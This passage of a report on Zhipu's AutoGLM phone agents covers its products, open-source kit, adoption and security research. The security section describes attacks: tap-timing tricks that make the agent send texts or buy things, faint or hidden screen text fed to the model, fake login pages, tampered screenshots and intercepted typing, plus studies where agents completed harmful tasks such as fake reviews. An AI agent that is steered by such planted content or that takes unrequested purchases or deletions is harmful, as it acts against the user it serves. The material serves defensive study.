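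According to the AI Agent Index, users had to decide whether to publish a blog post, as well as log in and pay. But Xu describes the agent writing content, making videos, presentations and podcasts, and publishing them directly on Xiaohongshu and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Both accounts may be accurate if the agent posts after the user approves.

In November 2024, Zhipu had shown AutoGLM tapping through the screens to send a digital cash gift, so stopping before payment was the company's choice.

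While the agent works, the user sees only a brief log of its actions, such as the pages it has searched, and none of its reasoning. A user who returns from a game to find an odd order would have little evidence of where the agent went wrong.

The only benchmark score in the launch coverage is for OSWorld, which consists of desktop tasks. zhangxinyue reports that AutoGLM scored 48.1, ahead of ChatGPT Agent and Claude 4 Sonnet. The bubble-tea order illustrates the design well, but there is no success rate for phone orders like it. Neither Xu nor Gong reports how often AutoGLM 2.0 succeeded, and Gong adds that stability, account security and privacy remained problems for AutoGLM and its competitors.

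### Open-AutoGLM: the agent as a kit

Zhipu published Open-AutoGLM on 8 December 2025. TechNode's *Zhipu AI open sources AutoGLM* (2025) describes a package of trained models, a framework and tools for controlling a phone, working demonstrations, software for adapting the agent to Android devices, and documentation. The release supported the main functions of more than 50 popular Chinese apps, including WeChat, Taobao, Douyin and Meituan.

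The model, AutoGLM-Phone-9B, has the same architecture as GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, an image-reading model that Zhipu had released in July. Its model card, *AutoGLM-Phone-9B*, lists the MobileRL paper and the original AutoGLM paper as papers to cite. Zhipu therefore probably trained the model with some version of MobileRL, although the card gives no details.

Two recordings on the project page show the kit operating English-language apps. In one, the agent finds the top-rated cinema nearby and starts walking directions in Google Maps. In the other, it likes three posts by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy on X and summarises them. Zhipu chose both tasks, as it had in 2024.

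Zhipu released the model under the MIT licence and the code under Apache 2.0, both open-source licences that allow commercial use. But the model card opens with a warning that the project is for research and education only, and it prohibits use for illegal data access, system interference or other unlawful activity. TechNode reported that Zhipu also invited phone makers to build working assistants from the release. The research-only warning is hard to reconcile with that invitation and with the licences, so a company planning a product would want Zhipu to clarify whether the warning restricts commercial use.

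Zhipu gave three reasons for opening the project. It did not want a few manufacturers to keep control of phone agents, because developers would then depend on those companies to open their APIs. It wanted users and businesses to be able to run the agent on their own systems, so that Zhipu would not receive their private chats, payments and photos. And after 32 months of work, it wanted other teams to build on what it had learned.

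These are reasonable arguments, and the first also suits Zhipu commercially. The company doesn't sell phones, so its agent can reach most people only if phone makers or app developers adopt it. The privacy argument holds only for people who run the model themselves, since anyone using a hosted model has to send it screenshots.

Setting up the kit takes some technical skill. A user has to prepare the phone for ADB, install Python and ADB on a computer, download the code and its dependencies, connect the phone and enter the details of a model service. Running the model oneself is harder. *【AI】智谱AutoGLM部署教程*, by the blogger 慕雪, cites the developers as saying that 24 gigabytes of graphics memory is barely enough, puts actual use at about 27, and recommends renting a server with 32 or 48. Few casual users will go through all this, so Open-AutoGLM is mainly for developers.

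Sina reports that Open-AutoGLM scored 76.71 points on hard tasks but only 68.68 on medium ones in SuperCLUE's June 2026 test. Sina's article explains that many medium tasks contained unstated requirements or several requests at once, while the hard ones were longer but more straightforward. If that is right, Open-AutoGLM was better at following a long list of steps than at working out what a user had left unsaid. Overall, it completed about 60% of tasks, far more than two other small agents in the test, GELab-Zero from the Chinese company StepFun (35%) and ByteDance's UI-TARS (18%).

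### Uptake and status in 2026

Open-AutoGLM attracted a lot of attention even though it is awkward to install. SourcePulse, a site that tracks open-source projects, listed it with 25,366 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub in May 2026, five months after its release. A star is only a bookmark, so downloads are a somewhat better sign of use. The model card has shown 19,466 downloads in one month, and it lists eight compressed versions of the model. The downloadable Rumination model has drawn far less interest, with a monthly download count as low as 95.

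None of these figures shows how many people regularly use an AutoGLM agent. Zhipu's documentation, *AutoGLM-Phone-Multilingual*, says partnerships have confirmed that the model is practical and stable, but names no partners. At least one phone maker, ZTE, used its own model instead, in the agent that won SuperCLUE's test.

*AutoGLM-Phone-Multilingual* advertises the hosted phone model as new and free for a limited time but gives no date for the offer, so it is unclear whether developers can still use it for free.

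The state of the consumer products is also unclear. The AI Agent Index found that the web version of AutoGLM 2.0 was free to use but closed-source on 9 December 2025. Open-AutoGLM had been released the day before, but that kit is separate from the cloud service. AI Agent Store's *AutoGLM Rumination*, a directory entry from 2026, reports that Rumination's old web address now leads to an AutoGLM site for writing reports. Zhipu seems to have merged Rumination into the main product, though a directory entry is weak evidence.

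In March 2026, Zhipu released another agent, AutoClaw, which CnTechPost's *Zhipu launches AutoClaw for one-click local AI deployment to rival tech giants* (2026) describes as a local version of the agent software OpenClaw with more than 50 preinstalled skills. It runs on a personal computer and installs with one click, so users avoid the kind of setup that Open-AutoGLM requires. AutoClaw doesn't replace a phone agent, and its launch doesn't prove that Zhipu has stopped developing AutoGLM.

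## Permissions and security: what documents and attack experiments show

Each Android app has its own protected storage and needs the user's permission to use the camera, contacts or text messages, so a weather app can't read a user's chats. AutoGLM can't work within those limits. To order a coffee and tell a friend about it, the agent has to see and tap the screens of both Meituan and WeChat.

This makes the agent a useful target. A malicious game without permission to send texts can still get one sent by tricking the agent into tapping "send" in the messaging app. Android allows the tap because it comes from a program that the user authorised. Security researchers call a program in the agent's position a confused deputy, meaning one with real authority that someone else controls.

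### Whose phone the agent operates

AutoGLM's three access routes carry different risks. The accessibility service used in 2024 worked on the user's own phone, where the user was already signed in to their accounts. Zhang, Xie and colleagues point out in *(A)I Sees What You Don't* (2026) that an accessibility service can receive whatever anyone types in any app, including passwords.

Open-AutoGLM reaches the same accounts through ADB. The user must keep a developer function switched on while the agent is in use, and the computer that controls the phone also becomes a possible target. Zhang and colleagues tested five agent frameworks, and in all but Open-AutoGLM, an attack that began on the phone could run commands on the connected computer.

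With a cloud phone, the agent doesn't operate the user's handset, so a mistaken tap can't delete the photos stored there, and a malicious app on the handset can't interfere with the agent's screen. But a wrong order placed through the user's Meituan account costs just as much as one placed from the handset, and everything the agent sees passes through a company's servers.

Zhipu's answer to the privacy problem is private deployment. Running Open-AutoGLM privately keeps the screen from Zhipu, but the agent still acts on a real phone with real contacts. With a cloud phone, the agent stays off the user's handset, but Zhipu can see the screen. Someone who runs Open-AutoGLM with a hosted model gets neither protection. That may well be the usual arrangement, because few people own a graphics card that can run the model.

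### What Zhipu has documented

The AI Agent Index examined the closed cloud product in December 2025. It notes the stop control and the user's approval of logins, payments and posts. It also classes the user as an "approver", who steps in only when the agent meets an obstacle it can't resolve alone. That classification is based on a demonstration video.

The index entry lists "None found" for technical guardrails, risk evaluation, internal safety results, outside testing and rewards for reporting security flaws. The index's researchers looked for risk evaluations in the original AutoGLM paper and the MobileRL and ComputerRL papers.

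"None found" means that the researchers found no public document, and Zhipu may have done tests that it hasn't published. The label needs care because the entry has "None found" under sandboxing (confining a program so that it can't affect other systems) but elsewhere describes AutoGLM as working on sandboxed cloud computers. Still, Zhipu has published very little about how the agent behaves when something goes wrong.

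The index also links to a user agreement dated 8 July 2025 and a privacy policy dated 23 July, both from before AutoGLM 2.0 launched on 20 August. The entry doesn't cover how long Zhipu keeps screenshots or whether it trains models on them, the terms that matter most to someone logging in to WeChat on a cloud phone.

### Confirmation and takeover

Takeover protects passwords well because the user types them and the model never has to handle them. Confirmation is harder to get right because the agent has to judge which taps need it. An agent that asks before every tap saves the user no effort.

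*PhoneHarness* (2026), a benchmark that tests AutoGLM-Phone among other agents, sorts its safety tasks into those the agent may complete directly, those it must ask about first, and those it should refuse or leave to the user. The benchmark checks the agent's actions as well as its final message, because an agent can ask for permission to send an email after it has already sent it.

A request for user confirmation usually appears only if the model classifies the action as sensitive, so anyone who can manipulate the model's input may be able to stop the request from appearing.

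AutoGLM's model often fails to respond sensibly at risky moments even when nobody is attacking it. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 700 such moments from real phone use in more than 130 apps and asked eight models for the next action. In one case, the user has asked for a song and the screen offers a paid subscription. The safe action is to stop and ask the user, and the unsafe one is to subscribe. A model may also avoid spending money without showing any judgement, by doing something irrelevant such as leaving the page.

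| Model | Safe action | Unsafe action | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.0% | 10.4% | 27.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.9% | 7.9% | 34.2% |
| AutoGLM 9B | 19.0% | 9.5% | 71.5% |
| GELab-Zero 4B | 10.5% | 41.5% | 48.0% |

These figures cover the 684 cases that the researchers could score automatically. AutoGLM chose the unsafe action in about 65 of them, a slightly lower rate than Gemini's. It chose the safe action in only about 130 and did nothing relevant in the other 489, so its low rate of unsafe actions is weak evidence that it is one of the safer agents. If Zhipu makes the model more capable without improving its judgement, some of those 489 could become unsafe actions.

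When AutoGLM acted relevantly, it was right two-thirds of the time, well above GELab-Zero's 20%, although the cases it engaged with may have been the easier ones. Tang and colleagues also found that changes to the test's rules could affect how often models did nothing useful, so the 71.5% may not be due to inability alone. Most of the researchers work at Tencent, which owns WeChat and so has a stake in how people judge phone agents.

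### A tap that lands in the wrong app

A few seconds pass between an agent's screenshot and its tap. Android delivers the tap to whatever is at the tapped point when the tap arrives. If a phone call comes in during those seconds, a tap meant for "send" may answer the call.

For *Mind the Gap*, Qian, Qian and colleagues (2026) built an app that deliberately causes this kind of mismatch. The app had none of the permissions that Android classes as dangerous, such as access to contacts and text messages. They tested it on six Android agents with 15 harmful tasks, ranging from switching an alarm on or off to sending a text, sharing a photo and making a purchase.

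Thirteen of the 15 attack tasks succeeded against AutoGLM, including the text and the purchase. All 15 succeeded against two other agents, and ten succeeded against AppAgent, the most resistant. AppAgent did better mostly because a technical limitation kept it from completing the longer attacks.

The two attack tasks that failed against AutoGLM were uninstalling an app and deleting all files, both of which involved a confirmation screen. Qian and colleagues attribute the failed file deletion to a notification that happened to cover the delete button on their test phone, so that failure doesn't show that AutoGLM noticed the danger. In a separate test, they showed the agents a screen asking them to confirm a deletion. AutoGLM declined in all ten trials when the malicious app had shown it nothing beforehand. When the app had first displayed a plausible but misleading reason for the deletion,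 AutoGLM approved it in all ten trials. The other five agents approved it in three to eight trials out of ten.

Faster agents are only slightly safer. AutoGLM took between 4.2 and 5.2 seconds on average from screenshot to tap, the shortest delay of the five agents the researchers timed, but this still left enough time for the attack. Some obvious precautions increase the risk. Giving the model more time to check its reasoning also gives the attacker more time to act. Restricting the agent to a list of approved apps backfired too, because an agent that ended up in the wrong app quickly returned to the malicious one, where the attacker could try again.

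Error recovery, which Zhipu's researchers consider crucial, can therefore help an attacker. AutoGLM returned to the malicious app by itself 45.7% of the time, while three of the other agents always did. AutoGLM's weaker recovery gave it some protection, though the attack researchers had a way around that too.

The result of 13 out of 15 shows what a prepared attacker can do, but it doesn't measure how often attacks would work on ordinary users. The researchers measured the agents' timing and the target apps' layouts beforehand and chose apps that suited the longer attacks. They also report each task only as a success or failure, without the number of attempts.

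### Seven attacks on Open-AutoGLM

Zhang and colleagues looked for weaknesses in what agents see and in how they communicate with the phone. They tried seven attacks on five open-source frameworks, running each attack 20 times per framework. Only one of the seven failed against Open-AutoGLM.

| Aim of the attack | Access the malicious app needs | Result against Open-AutoGLM |
|---|---|---|
| Show the model text too faint for the user to notice | Drawing over other apps | Model read it in 18 to 20 trials |
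| Place text where the screenshot includes it but the display hides it | Drawing over other apps | Model read it |
| Imitate a login page | Accessibility service | Succeeded in 20 trials |
| Alter a screenshot on its way to the model | Shared storage | Succeeded in 20 trials |
| Intercept text that the agent enters | None | Succeeded in 20 trials |
| Record text entered in any app | Accessibility service | Succeeded in 20 trials |
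| Run commands on the connected computer | Depends on the method | Failed |

The definition of success varied by row. For the faint text, the hidden text and the altered screenshot, an attack succeeded if the model read or recognised the planted material, most of which was harmless, such as a plain sentence or an app's icon. Those results show that an attacker can get a message to the model unseen, but not how often AutoGLM would obey it.

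The fake login page is stronger evidence, because the agent tried to enter the user's credentials. For Open-AutoGLM, the interception of typed text may be the most worrying result. The kit sends all its text through a keyboard app in a way that lets a malicious app read it without needing any permission. A name, an account number or a private message could leak even if the model makes no mistake.

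By contrast, a malicious app that records text through an accessibility service isn't really exploiting a flaw in the agent, because it could record a person's typing just as well.

Open-AutoGLM resisted command injection through an ordinary programming precaution. It encodes text before passing it on, so the computer never runs it as a command. The other four frameworks failed this test in all 20 trials.

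Both experiments assume the user has already installed a malicious app. People who install apps only from well-vetted stores face less risk, but how much less is uncertain because none of the 67 scanners on the malware-checking service VirusTotal flagged the app that Qian and colleagues built. Both teams tested open-source agents in laboratories, so their results don't apply directly to Zhipu's cloud phones. A cloud phone would still be exposed to misleading content in web pages and messages. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a picture sent through a chat app could carry hidden instructions even if the phone has no malicious app, but they report no success rate for this attack.

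The frameworks' GitHub pages had no dedicated channel for confidential security reports, so the researchers used public project contacts and outside reporting services to report their findings.

### Proposed defences

Several of the repairs are straightforward. An agent can check which app is in front before and after each action, and take a new screenshot if the app has changed unexpectedly. It can send screenshots directly to the computer instead of saving them where other apps can reach them, as the MobA framework already does. It can also restrict its text channel to its own keyboard app. Raising the contrast of screenshots would expose some faint text.

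The agent developer cannot fix some other problems alone. Android gives an agent no reliable sign that a login page is genuine, so Google would have to provide one. Zhang and colleagues recommend basing confirmation on what an action does rather than on the model's reading of a screen that someone may have altered. They describe these measures but do not test them, and Qian and colleagues also call for new defences without testing any.

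*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence, tested with AutoGLM-Phone-9B, that puts a second model between the agent and the phone. This "Guardian" gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 1. If the score is below a threshold, the action goes ahead. If not, another model decides whether to ask the user, have the agent reconsider, or stop. The user's original request stays fixed throughout, and the Guardian and this other model treat text on the screen as evidence about the situation, never as an instruction.

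CORA sets the threshold with a method called conformal risk control. It takes a set of *n* steps that people or software have labelled as harmful or safe, and chooses the highest threshold for which

(harmful steps let through + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Here α is the largest acceptable share of harmful steps. With 1,075 labelled steps and a limit of 5%, the threshold can let through at most 52 harmful ones, because 53/1,076 is just under 5%. If future steps resemble the labelled ones, the expected rate of harmful actions will stay within the limit. That condition is a serious weakness against attackers, who have an incentive to create situations the labelled steps don't cover.

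Feng and colleagues tested the system on 150 tasks. A third were harmful requests from the user, a third involved misleading content on the screen, and a third were ordinary requests in which the agent might make a damaging mistake.

| System | Harmful actions, share of all steps | Harmful actions, share of executed steps | Steps executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGLM alone | 3.58% | 6.42% | 44.4% |
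| AutoGLM with safety instructions | 4.30% | 7.51% | 45.5% |
| CORA | 4.37% | 5.34% | 79.8% |

Telling AutoGLM to be careful didn't make it safer. Whether CORA helped depends on the measure. A smaller share of the actions it carried out were harmful, but it carried out many more actions, so harmful ones made up a slightly larger share of all steps. The paper labels the last column "goal achievement", but its appendix defines this as the share of steps executed, and a higher share isn't clearly better on tasks chosen for their danger.

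The published figures are also inconsistent. By the paper's definitions, harmful actions can't be a larger share of all steps than of executed steps, yet for GPT-5 the paper reports 0.40% of all steps and 0.34% of executed steps. In one component test, the system let through 5.67% harmful actions, above the 5% limit. On 20 ordinary AndroidWorld tasks, AutoGLM completed six alone and eight with CORA, a difference that could be due to chance. A separate check on each action is a sensible design, but these results are weak evidence that CORA makes AutoGLM safer.

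### Whether the app has to agree

Even a perfectly secure agent might need the app owner's permission as well as the user's. ByteDance faced this issue with its Doubao phone assistant. Zhang and colleagues class Doubao as a first-party agent, one that comes installed on the phone and has access that Android denies to ordinary apps.

ByteDance released a preview of the assistant in December 2025 on a phone from ZTE's Nubia brand. Within days, users reported that WeChat was logging them out or refusing their logins. Tencent suggested that WeChat's existing security controls had reacted to the assistant. ByteDance maintained that the assistant acted only with the user's authorisation. Despite the user's consent and the phone maker's cooperation, ByteDance switched off the assistant's control of WeChat and then restricted its use in financial apps, some games and schemes that reward users for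 activity.

The users' case is that the account is theirs, and that using an agent is like handing the phone to a friend for help, but more convenient. For someone who can't easily see or use a touchscreen, an agent may be the only practical way to use an app. Agent developers also worry that a few companies could end up controlling phone agents, which Zhipu gave as a reason for opening its code.

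App makers have commercial reasons to resist agents, which close advertisements and don't browse. Better reasons are that a WeChat screen contains messages from people who never agreed to let an agent read them, and that one person with an agent can act at a scale no friend with a borrowed phone could.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients*, studied this kind of misuse on real phones and 27 commercial apps, using agents built on nine commercial and open-source models. Agents on physical phones completed 68.8% of harmful tasks on average. One small open model took 58 seconds per task, compared with 78 for a person. Simple defences stopped some blatant cases but did little against coordinated fake reviews and traffic, where each step looks like something an ordinary customer might do.

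Apps also have trouble distinguishing agents from human users. Websites can often recognise an automated browser by technical traces, but Sun and colleagues note that an agent tapping in a phone app leaves none. Qian and colleagues are less pessimistic about detection, because agents' taps and swipes tend to be unnaturally regular. However, detecting an agent doesn't reveal whether it is buying lunch or posting fake reviews.

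If agents identified themselves, an app could accept a lunch order from one but limit bulk reviews. The AI Agent Index found no sign that AutoGLM identifies itself. Developers have a reason to avoid this, since an app that can recognise an agent can also block it, as apps did with Doubao's agent.

The Chinese rules in the index's entry don't settle the matter. Zhipu has registered its ChatGLM algorithms and model under the country's measures for generative AI services, and it says that it labels AI-generated content as national rules have required since September 2025. Those rules cover models and their output, while other regulations, including the online harassment provisions that Sun and colleagues used to define misuse, cover harm that someone does through an app. Neither group of rules was written for cases like an agent ordering a coffee with its user's approval but against the app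 operator's wishes.
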